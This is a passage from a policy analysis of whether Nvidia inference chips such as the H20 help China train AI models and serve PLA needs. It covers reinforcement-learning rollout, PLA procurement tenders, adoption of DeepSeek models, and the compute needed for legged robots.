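The difficult part for the laboratory is getting the data. An image model can't learn to tell two classes of submarine apart without labelled pictures of both, and a faster chip doesn't supply them. The laboratory also doesn't particularly need an H20. The researchers in the five-hour example used one older chip, and a laboratory could do the same work on Chinese hardware. Withholding H20s would therefore do little to prevent this use, even though it is the easiest to carry out.

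### Reinforcement learning

Engineers call the part of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its answers "rollout". After each round of scoring, the training software updates the model's parameters, and the updated model has to write a new set of answers.

This produces a lot of text. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, with up to 20,480 tokens per answer. If every answer had reached the limit, one step would have produced 168 million tokens, more than the entire fine-tuning set in the example above. The researchers also discarded problems that the model got always right or always wrong, because it can't learn from comparing those answers, and generated more answers to replace them.

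#### How much of the time goes into generating

Published measurements of generation's share of training range from about half to more than 95%. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, reports the highest figures. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, its 32-billion-parameter models spent 91% of training time generating on mathematics and 84% on code. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share rose above 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at up to 70% of computing resources for 16,000-token answers and identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed.

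Other tests give lower figures. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test on a model of the same size, with prompts and answer lengths taken from real Microsoft Azure traffic. Generation took 49% of each step, or 58% when the researchers lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. Gao and colleagues found that generation took 54% of the time for a model learning to fix software. Updating the parameters took another 23%, and starting up the simulated computers in which the model worked took 15%.

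Much of this spread comes from differences in answer length. A model that reasons at length before replying spends nearly all its time in decode, while a model that uses tools spends some of its time waiting for their results.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trained on every generated token once, generation would account for only a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes more than a quarter of the time because decode leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

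#### Experiments with H20s

Chinese researchers have tested this division of labour. Yan and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), Tsinghua and Ant Group, compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mixture of 24 of each. They trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. In the mixed cluster, the H20s generated the answers and the H800s updated the model. It finished 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the clusters with a single type of chip.

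The H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 for generating. Given the rental prices, an H800 therefore generated only about 5% faster than an H20, although it trained nearly nine times as fast. The 88 H20s could do both parts of the job on their own, but a large share of them had to work on updates, which they did slowly.

The two types of chip don't have to be in the same building. *StreamRL* (2025) describes an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model in which 32 H20s in a cloud data centre generated the answers and a separate cluster of H800s did the training. For the same hardware cost, this arrangement had 23% to 31% higher throughput than one that used only H800s.

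The H20's advantage disappears in some tasks. Gao and colleagues, at HKUST and Alibaba, compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total. In a mathematics task with few turns and long answers, the H20s took between 49% and 79% of the H800s' time. In a game with many turns, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time, because the model had to keep rereading a growing history, and this rereading is prefill, which the H20 does poorly. The researchers also tested a mixture of tasks, using 32 H800s for the updates and either 208 H20s, 72 H800s, or 64 H800s and 24 H20s for generation. The combination was fastest and the H20s alone were slowest.

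Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train agents, which take many turns to complete a task. This may make the H20 less useful than the mathematics experiments suggest, but it would still be useful for generation. When Alibaba trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its programming product Qoder, it used more than 3,000 GPUs and assigned five to generation for every one that updated the model. A company with a limited number of strong chips would want to keep them for the updates.

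Chinese companies have a limited supply of H800s, because they could buy them freely only until October 2023. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a training run for a 14-billion-parameter model on 72 H800s, 40 of which were used only to generate outputs. If H20s had done that work, all 72 H800s could have been used for training. Selling H20s to a country can therefore add to its training capacity even if the H20s are never used to update a model's parameters.

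#### Training with scattered hardware

Generation can be spread even more widely. Jaghouar and colleagues, at the American start-up Prime Intellect, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with chips contributed by volunteers around the world. The volunteers' machines generated answers and sent them to a central cluster, which updated the model and sent back the new parameters. Distributing the 62 GB parameter file took 14 minutes on average, during which the machines could keep working with a slightly older version. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as updating the model.

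The experiment shows that the generating machines don't need fast links to one another or memory for gradients and optimiser state, and that consumer graphics cards can take part. However, the model improved only slightly. Its score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on the 2025 edition rose from 64.8 to 64.9. Jaghouar and colleagues attributed the small gain to their starting model, which its developer had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning.

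Reinforcement learning on small models does not require H20s or large clusters. In the study of human decisions, reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model took 80 hours on four H100s, or 320 chip-hours, compared with five chip-hours for ordinary fine-tuning on the A100. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that runs with models of about that size finished within 24 hours on 64 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips. A Chinese laboratory could therefore do this work without American hardware, although it would want more and better chips for a larger model.

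### Synthetic data

A developer can also use inference chips to generate synthetic training text. A strong model produces worked solutions, dialogues or translations, and the developer filters out the bad ones and trains a second model on the rest. Tencent lists synthetic data first among the technical advantages of its Hunyuan-Large model.

The H20 can easily handle these quantities. Ant Group ran DeepSeek's R1 on servers with eight H20s each, and each server generated about 5,700 tokens per second. At that rate, one server would generate 100 million tokens in about five hours, and could then fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on them in another two and a half hours. In about 20 days, a hundred servers would generate a trillion tokens, or about 7% as much text as DeepSeek used for V3.

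Most of that text would need checking. A program can verify a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, but checking a thousand invented intelligence reports for accuracy is much harder. A model also can't supply facts it never learned, such as the sound of a particular foreign submarine. Synthetic data is therefore most useful for general skills like reasoning and programming, and less useful for the specialised knowledge a military would most want to add.

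### How much do H20s add to frontier models?

IFP held that reinforcement learning and synthetic data had made inference chips critical to developing frontier models. Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge*, also opposed the sales, but for a different reason. He argued that the H20 threatened American competitiveness because it would let China serve more users and run more agents, and "not necessarily" because it would lead to more advanced models.

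They disagreed about where improvements in AI come from. US chip controls date from a time when most developers expected progress to come from ever larger pretraining runs, the work for which the H20 is least useful. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that rules based on that expectation, including the chip controls, would become less effective if developers improved models through reasoning and other later stages instead. He noted that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining was reaching its limits.

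Later experiments support IFP on the narrower point. H20s are good at a part of reinforcement learning that takes at least half the time, and Chinese companies have built software to use them for it. But the tests reported to have used H20s involved models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the best results came from pairing H20s with stronger chips. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model, so a frontier developer still needs hardware for pretraining, which the H20 does badly. We can only infer from these smaller tests how much H20s have improved China's best models. Hausenloy's argument rests on fewer assumptions because it concerns running models, which is the chip's intended use.

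### Groq-type chips and edge modules

Dedicated inference chips are harder to use for training. Groq's LPU holds a model's parameters in built-in memory, which is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The first generation had about 230 MB per chip, so a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would need about 30 chips just to run. Training the same model, at 16 bytes per parameter, would take nearly 490 chips, not counting the memory for intermediate results. Later versions have more memory, but the shortage results from the design. Groq also wrote its software to run finished models, so a buyer would have to develop the backward pass and the optimiser without much help.

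An LPU could in principle still contribute to reinforcement learning by generating the answers while GPUs process the prompts and update the model's parameters. The owner would have to load the new parameters into hundreds of LPUs after every few updates. If Nvidia sold a version in China that works with locally available processors, generating answers for reinforcement learning would be the most plausible way for it to assist training.

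Edge modules are weaker still. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin has up to 64 GB of memory, and full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model needs nearly twice that. Its memory bandwidth is about a twentieth of the H20's. LoRA fine-tuning of a small model would fit, but anyone with access to a desktop graphics card would fine-tune the model there and copy the result to the module, as robot makers do with controllers they train in simulation. Buying thousands of modules and connecting them wouldn't make sense either, because Nvidia designed them to work alone inside a machine and they have no equivalent of the links between data-centre GPUs.

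The concern that inference chips can be repurposed for training thus applies mainly to cut-down GPUs such as the H20. It gives governments a reason to restrict the H20, though the concern is stronger for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The case for restricting a Jetson has to rest on what the module does aboard a robot or drone, because the training concern barely applies to it.

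## What does the Chinese military want AI chips for?

The PLA wants AI chips for jobs such as translating foreign documents, cracking passwords, and coordinating drones. Most of the public evidence comes from its own tenders. Many of the requests are small, often for a single server with eight chips.

Chinese leaders divide the PLA's modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation brought in modern machinery, and informatisation connects forces through networks and data. The third stage, "intelligentisation", uses AI to analyse that data so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. China's state-owned defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the necessary technology, so the PLA increasingly buys from commercial companies.

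American chips can help the PLA directly or indirectly. They help directly when a military unit or laboratory obtains them, usually from a Chinese reseller, or rents time on them. They help indirectly when a civilian company uses them to train or run a model that the PLA then adopts. A ban on sales to military customers can block only the direct route.

### What the PLA has asked suppliers for

The broadest study of the PLA's plans is *China's Military AI Wish List*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) analysed more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the tenders with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. Their definition of "AI-related" includes robots, virtual reality and data storage, so the total includes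 more than requests for AI software and chips. They left most chip requests to a later study, and did not count tenders by purpose because many were vague or had several purposes.

CSET found no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the contracts were small and had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was trying out a lot of ideas cheaply. The tenders are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual documents because they were sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check its reading of them. The AI-related tenders were also a tiny share of the PLA's procurement notices. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. If it did so throughout 2023 and 2024, only about one notice in 2,000 was AI-related by CSET's definition.

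In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that they had found hundreds of tenders for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They promised a fuller report on these requests, but it was not among CSET's newest publications in September 2026.

#### Translation and document analysis

In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a system based on a DeepSeek model that could translate several languages, extract key facts, answer questions, write documents and analyse flight paths. Probasco and colleagues found earlier requests for software to translate Ukrainian texts, translate streaming English audio and video, and recognise the voices of key leaders.

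A single server is enough for this work. When Ant Group ran DeepSeek's R1, each of its eight-H20 servers read about 16,500 tokens per second or generated about 5,700. At those speeds, a server that alternated between reading a text and writing the translation would translate roughly 270 million words a day. A military unit wouldn't have Ant Group's tuned software, but at a tenth of the speed it could still translate about 270 full-length books a day. Translation also suits the H20 because the output is about as long as the input.

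#### Decision support and targeting

A decision-support system gathers information for a commander and suggests what to do. PLA units have asked for systems that predict political events from news and social media, combine intelligence about a target's location, and track ships with data from several kinds of sensor. Most of the targeting requests in CSET's sample were about finding, identifying and following targets, and a few were about assessing damage after a strike. Many armed forces are developing such systems, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA also wants them because it lacks trust in its officers' decisions.

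The more data such a system handles, the more hardware it needs. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, which relays a Business Insider investigation, describes a tender for an "intelligent decision-making" system that would run a DeepSeek model on four Nvidia RTX 6000 graphics cards, which fit in one server. A system that collected news from around the world, or recorded normal underwater noise across an ocean, would need a data centre. CSET found requests for extra storage and computing to support such ocean projects.

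Finding a vehicle or ship in an image takes much less computing. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, favours strict export controls but concedes that several military uses of AI, particularly image recognition, don't necessarily require advanced chips. An edge module can run an image model on board a drone, and a server can search satellite pictures. Training the model takes more computing than running it, but doesn't require a data centre. In June 2025, the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a system that detects targets in aerial or satellite images, and stated that it used A100s for training, according to a Reuters review carried by the Taipei Times (2025).

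In the same review, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The claimed speed is about 208 scenarios per second, and an H20 server generating 5,700 tokens per second could write only about 20 words on each. The researchers either had much more hardware or, more likely, used the language model to direct a conventional simulation. The comparison with humans is also odd, because it gives the planners only about 17 seconds per scenario.

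#### Cyber operations

In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. The unit wanted it to work with DeepSeek and other large models and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". One AI server could run the model, and ordinary computers could serve as the targets.

In January 2024, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force requested A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program, according to *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business and procurement records. Computer systems usually store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. Hashcat scrambles enormous numbers of guesses in the same way and checks whether any match a stolen hash. Since no guess depends on another,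 a GPU can test many at once, and a second server doubles the speed.

Hashcat doesn't use an AI model, so not every tender for an AI chip is for running AI models. Hashcat's speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, so the H20 would probably be a poor choice for it.

WireScreen also describes a cyber unit that bought A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and other American companies. It interprets the purchases as parts of a range for practising cyberattacks. That is plausible because foreign networks commonly use this equipment, but it is an inference from the list of purchases.

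#### Propaganda

McFaul and Bresnick describe a tender for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. In the earlier sample, one buyer wanted a deepfake system that would collect video, images, audio and text in at least ten languages. Operators could search this library for material to replace faces in videos or create whole scenes with sound. Another buyer wanted a language model to search the internet for information about people it might try to influence. The PLA also asked for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet.

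A single server or a good desktop graphics card can generate social media posts and swap faces in videos. Portable equipment would presumably contain similar hardware. Monitoring the whole internet requires a data centre, mainly because there is so much material to collect and store.

#### Simulation and weapons modelling

In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 H100s for "electromagnetic-characterization" and "infrared-characterization" modelling, which probably means predicting how objects look to radar and heat sensors. It planned to use the language models DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Two or three H100s would be enough to run both. The laboratory may have wanted more so it could adapt the models to its own data, since Tencent Cloud recommends 16 GPUs for fine-tuning all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model.

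Two months later, a PLA buyer sought a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest that this could include modelling weapons, but the phrase is too vague for us to be sure. The H20 is badly suited to traditional physics simulation, which uses 64-bit numbers for precision. Nvidia lists it at about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 34 trillion for the H100. The H20 would be more useful for running an AI model as part of a simulation.

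Some simulations need far more computing. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or about six weeks on 10,000 processor cores. The supplier also had to be able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 GPUs. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a New York Times report that units seeking Nvidia chips included nuclear weapons developers and war game designers. Simulating a nuclear explosion in detail requires a supercomputer, though a war game can run on a server.

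#### Groups of uncrewed vehicles

One PLA buyer wanted a DeepSeek-based command system for an "unmanned cluster". Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that could recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human intervention. In one patent, Beihang University, known for military aviation research, used DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions about small, slow, low-flying targets.

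These systems need two kinds of hardware. A server at a command post can turn an officer's order into a task for each vehicle. The vehicles need edge modules to steer, avoid collisions and keep following a target, because an enemy may jam their radio links. The robot dogs that the PLA has asked for need edge modules for the same reason.

Chinese military researchers disagree about whether a drone should also carry a language model. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some at the National University of Defense Technology consider DeepSeek's models suitable for edge devices. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy think R1 is too large for small vehicles and see V3 as a more compact alternative. But V3 has the same 671 billion parameters as R1, so both need a server, and a drone could carry only a much smaller model.

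### Buying the chips directly

The best evidence of military demand for inference chips is three tenders that Business Insider found on the PLA's procurement site. Each was for at least eight H20s (at least 24 in total) to run the 671-billion-parameter version of R1, which fits in the memory of eight H20s but not of eight H100s. The buyers had evidently chosen the H20 to run a model rather than train one. The story appeared days after a Chinese regulator began investigating whether the H20 contained a backdoor (a hidden means of access), so parts of the PLA had wanted a chip that other officials distrusted.

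Other units asked for H100s in their original packaging and required the supplier to install them on site, perhaps to avoid used or counterfeit chips.

#### How often the PLA has sought Nvidia chips

WireScreen examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. In more than 540 of them, the buyer named a specific accelerator. The most common were:

- A100: 177 records
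- A800, a version of the A100 for China: 70
- H100: 58
- H800: 17

Most of this demand was for chips designed for training as well as inference. The A100 count may include requests made before October 2022, while Nvidia could still sell the chip in China, so it isn't a count of attempts to get around the controls. But requests for the A100, H100 and H800 continued after the United States banned their sale to China. The 70 records for the A800 date from the period of about a year when Nvidia could legally sell it there.

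The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the procurement records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military. Some tenders failed, and even a signed contract proves only that a supplier promised to deliver. WireScreen therefore went further than the evidence when it announced that the PLA "has been acquiring" these chips, as did the Foundation for Defense of Democracies when it wrote that the PLA had continued to purchase them.

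One supplier, Sitonholy, was a top-tier Nvidia partner in 2022 when it won a contract worth 780,000 yuan (about $117,000) to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. It is not known whether Sitonholy fulfilled the contract, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned it for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. Nvidia says it has had no business with Sitonholy for several years.

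Counting chip names can also miss purchases. WireScreen found that military buyers often wanted Nvidia accelerators inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, so the purchases looked like domestic equipment. A signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a construction contract.

#### Large clusters and rented chips

A few contracts were for much more than one server. NUDT awarded one worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes, or individual computers, at around $116,000 per node. WireScreen's announcement doesn't identify the processors, so the contract is good evidence that the PLA buys computing on a large scale but weak evidence about whether it buys American chips.

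The PLA also rents chips. Its Joint Logistics Support Force signed a 20-million-yuan (about $2.8 million) agreement for GPU time from Paratera, a commercial computing company. This would pay for about 60 chips running continuously for a year at $5.28 an hour each, the rental price that Yan and colleagues used for an H800. The chips would stay in a civilian data centre and the military would use them over a network, so customs officers would have no shipment to stop.

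#### Military-linked universities

The evidence of completed purchases is stronger for universities than for the PLA. The most closely watched universities are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which have long done defence research. All seven are on the US Entity List, so American companies need a licence to export to them and should normally expect a refusal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, which relays a Reuters report, two of the seven bought A100s after the ban. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang bought a workstation with four in March 2026.

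Universities have since sought newer chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* identified at least seven military-linked universities that were trying to buy or rent H200s. Bloomberg did not find out whether they succeeded, and saw no evidence of export violations or of attempts to get large numbers of chips. In November 2026, AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reported that a blacklisted university with close ties to the PLA had bought H200s the previous month.

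The PLA's own institutions have also tried to buy Nvidia chips. According to Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, based on more than 100 tenders and academic papers, the PLA Air Force Medical University issued a tender in August 2025 for eight H200s to train language models for medical AI and biosurveillance (monitoring for disease outbreaks).

A wider search of university contracts turned up more chips but less sign of military use. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. Its examples include tenders as well as completed contracts, and the stated purposes are all civilian: a hospital's AI platform,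 communications management, remote control of a container terminal and a smart classroom. C4ADS is concerned because many buyers have links to the defence industry, though it describes Peking University's links as indirect.

The 56 chips are therefore better evidence that restricted hardware still reaches China than that the PLA uses it. C4ADS (2026) argued in a fuller report in September that its total was almost certainly too low, because it had counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents.

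Patents provide some evidence of what happens after a purchase. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the two years before October 2025 in which researchers at NUDT and the Seven Sons referred to using A100s, compared with 15 for AI work on Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the A100s had arrived before the ban. A patent doesn't mean that anyone has built the invention, but it shows more than a tender because the researchers describe hardware they say they have used.

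#### Does the PLA rely on American chips?

Nvidia argues that the Chinese military (PLA) does not rely on its chips. In June 2026, a spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", because China had millions of domestic chips to spare. Another spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters in 2025 that military use of restricted chips would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* reports that Rizzo also contrasted the small numbers of chips in the procurement records with the hundred thousand or more that advanced AI systems usually use.

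The public records support Nvidia's position on reliance. They don't show how many chips the PLA has, how much of its computing they provide, or whether it has used any of them in combat. Most of the tenders and contracts that The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* examined did not state an intended use. The PLA has also been buying domestic hardware, and Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation found that in 2025 it made more use of contractors that claimed to use only Chinese components. None of these studies include classified purchases, so the PLA could have many more American chips than are documented, but tenders can't show whether it does.

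Nvidia's argument about numbers is weaker when applied to how useful the chips would be. A hundred thousand chips might be a reasonable comparison for training a frontier model, but translating documents or fine-tuning an open model takes about eight. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said of the universities' requests that one server was enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons development, and that the work would run significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips.

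The Rocket Force university's work complicates Rizzo's point about support. The university was still citing A100s in a patent nearly three years after the ban. The chips may have been old, but its researchers had used them to train a model for detecting targets.

According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November 2026 that China's military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons because Chinese processors still lagged behind. The military could want faster chips even if slower Chinese ones are adequate, so this demand does not settle whether Chinese chips could take over all of this work.

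### Adopting models trained on American chips

The PLA can also benefit from American chips indirectly, without buying any. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, developed R1 from it, and published the parameters of both. Any PLA unit can download these models and run them on its own computers.

Many PLA units seem to have chosen DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved its models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of tenders involving DeepSeek over about six months. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometres per hour.

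The PLA can run these models on Chinese hardware. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, builds its computing equipment mainly around Huawei processors. A unit that buys such a system can benefit from the American chips used to train the model without having any itself. Many other Chinese models would bring the same benefit. Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China found that developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024.

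McFaul and Bresnick conclude that restricting chips would slow the PLA by slowing the civilian laboratories that develop China's best models. This argument is strongest for tasks where a better model helps a lot, such as finding weaknesses in software. It is weaker for routine translation, which existing models do well. Export rules also cannot take away models that the PLA has already downloaded.

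The PLA can also use open models from American companies. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 tender was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's output.

Inference chips contribute to this route mainly by helping civilian companies improve their models through reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Companies also use the chips to serve models to customers, but that matters less to the PLA because most of the chip requests McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for hardware on the military's own premises.

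Adoption is still at an early stage. Reported uses include non-combat work in military hospitals and in planning for defence mobilisation. Chinese defence researchers have complained about unpredictable delays, tests with too few examples, and tactical advice that sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Some also worry that publishing a model's code and parameters makes the model easier for an enemy to manipulate.

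#### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

On 28 January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Drawing on documents that Nvidia had given the committee, he wrote that extensive technical support from Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train a near-frontier model on H800s despite the chips' reduced performance. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a supported product for business customers.

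Moolenaar supported the claim about training with two quotations from Nvidia's records. In them, Nvidia's staff credited an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and wrote that V3's full training took only 2.788 million H800 hours. But both phrases also appear in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, where DeepSeek describes its own work, and Nvidia's staff may have been repeating that report. The quotations are therefore poor evidence of how much Nvidia contributed, although the committee may have seen better evidence in the other documents.

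Moolenaar argued that even Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, had been unable to foresee the military use of DeepSeek's work, so exporters could not reliably make the promises about end users that the new H200 rule required. He did not claim that Nvidia had knowingly helped the PLA, and he acknowledged that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and that nothing in the public record had identified it as a military contractor.

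Nvidia replied that it would be "nonsensical" for the Chinese military to depend on American technology, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be 'nonsensical'*. Nvidia added that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", and that America should want its companies to compete for approved commercial customers. The point about dependence responds to concerns that the PLA would buy Nvidia's chips itself, but not to Moolenaar's main concern that the PLA could benefit from Nvidia's work with a civilian company without buying anything from Nvidia.

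DeepSeek's own role is also in dispute. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to questions. The tenders don't show whether this is true, because a contractor can build a military system on a published model without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. If contractors did that, vetting DeepSeek more carefully would not have stopped them.

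DeepSeek may be moving away from Nvidia in any case. *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), an AsiaAI.FYI newsletter, relays a Taiwanese report that DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips, worth about $2.56 billion, for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. If DeepSeek trains its next models on those chips, the PLA could adopt models trained without any American hardware.

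## How do these chips support legged robots?

Developers need AI chips to train a legged robot's software, and the robot needs an onboard processor to run it. Walking takes little computing. One graphics card can train a walking controller in minutes. A model that lets a robot follow a spoken instruction in an unfamiliar room takes tens of thousands of chip-hours to train and needs a much more powerful onboard computer. Restricting chips would do little to stop robots from walking, and the armed robot dogs that the PLA has displayed may not need to do much more than walk.

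### From simulation to a real robot

"Physical AI" is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. A legged robot's walking controller is a small neural network that reads the robot's speed, tilt and joint positions and sets a target angle for each joint, typically 50 times a second. Developers usually start by training the controller with reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated copies of the robot at once, because practising on real robots would be slow and would break many of them.

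Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Nvidia, described an influential version of this method in 2021 in *Learning to Walk in Minutes*. The largest part of their score measured how closely the robot followed a commanded speed:

score = exp(−(v* − v)² ÷ 0.25)

Here v* is the commanded speed and v the actual speed, in metres per second. A robot told to walk at 1 metre per second scores 1 if it does, 0.37 if it reaches half that speed, and 0.02 if it stands still. Smaller terms penalised collisions and wasted effort. The researchers simulated 4,096 robots on a single workstation graphics card and moved each one to harder terrain as it improved. In 20 minutes the robots got about 34 days of practice.

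A simulator can also draw what the robot's cameras would see. Nvidia's simulator, Isaac Sim, uses special ray-tracing circuits for this. The A100 and H100 lack these circuits, so Nvidia's system requirements exclude them. The H20 and H200 belong to the same family as the H100. For this step, a workstation graphics card would suit a developer better than the data-centre chips being debated in Washington.

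Data-centre chips matter more for training a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. Developers start with a model that already understands pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person controlling the robot. In OpenVLA, a model that a Stanford-led team released in 2024, seven numbers describe each movement of a robot arm: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The developers divided the range of each number into 256 steps and gave each step its own token, so the model can output a movement as a series of tokens, just as a language model outputs a sentence.

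These recordings are scarce. Robot developers have to collect thousands of hours of real-world data before they can label it, according to *Statement by Max Fenkell* (2026). Fenkell, who heads policy at the American data company Scale AI, told Congress that some Chinese warehouses run robots for up to 17 hours a day just to produce training data.

Next, engineers transfer the trained controller to the real robot. A controller trained in only one simulated world tends to fail outside it, because the real floor is more slippery or the motors are weaker. Developers therefore vary the friction, weight and sensor errors during training, and give the simulated robots random shoves. With enough variation, real conditions fall within the range the controller has trained on. The transfer needs hardly any computing, since a walking controller is a file of about a megabyte.

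That controller is also easy to run on board the robot. The 2021 network has about 290,000 parameters, so running it 50 times a second takes roughly 30 million operations per second, and a phone processor can do billions.

A VLA is far more demanding. Nvidia's strongest robot module, Jetson Thor, can read about 273 GB from its memory each second. OpenVLA takes up about 15 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and Thor must read all of it for each of the seven tokens in a movement, which limits it to at most 2.6 movements per second. Compressing the model to 4 bits would raise the limit to about 10, which is still too slow to keep a legged robot balanced. Developers often address this by pairing a large model, which sets a goal a few times a second, with a small, fast controller that moves the joints. Some newer models also generate a short sequence of movements at once.

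Battery life limits the on-board computer too. The humanoid robot that Nvidia announced with the Chinese robot maker Unitree in June has a 0.972 kWh battery that lasts about three hours, according to NVIDIA (2026), so the whole robot uses about 324 watts on average. Its Thor module can draw 40 to 130 watts, or 12% to 40% of that. In early 2027, Nvidia plans to release a module, the T3000, that is about half the size of Thor and uses half the power (박, 2026, *엔비디아, 차세대 로봇용 AI 컴퓨터 공개…휴머노이드 시장 공략*). It will have a little over 40% of Thor's rated speed. Modules like this would make it more practical to put a large model in a robot dog, which has less room for a battery.

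### How much computing each ability takes

Walking has stayed cheap to train. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, from 2025, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking controllers for two-legged robots on one RTX 4090, a gaming card. Two legs are harder to balance on than four. General robot models take vastly more, as the figures their developers have published show:

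| What the developers trained | Year | Hardware | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking, flat ground | 2021 | 1 workstation card | less than 0.07 |
| Four-legged walking, rough ground | 2021 | 1 workstation card | 0.33 |
| Two-legged walking | 2025 | 1 RTX 4090 | 0.25 |
| OpenVLA, 7 billion parameters | 2024 | 64 A100s | 21,500 |
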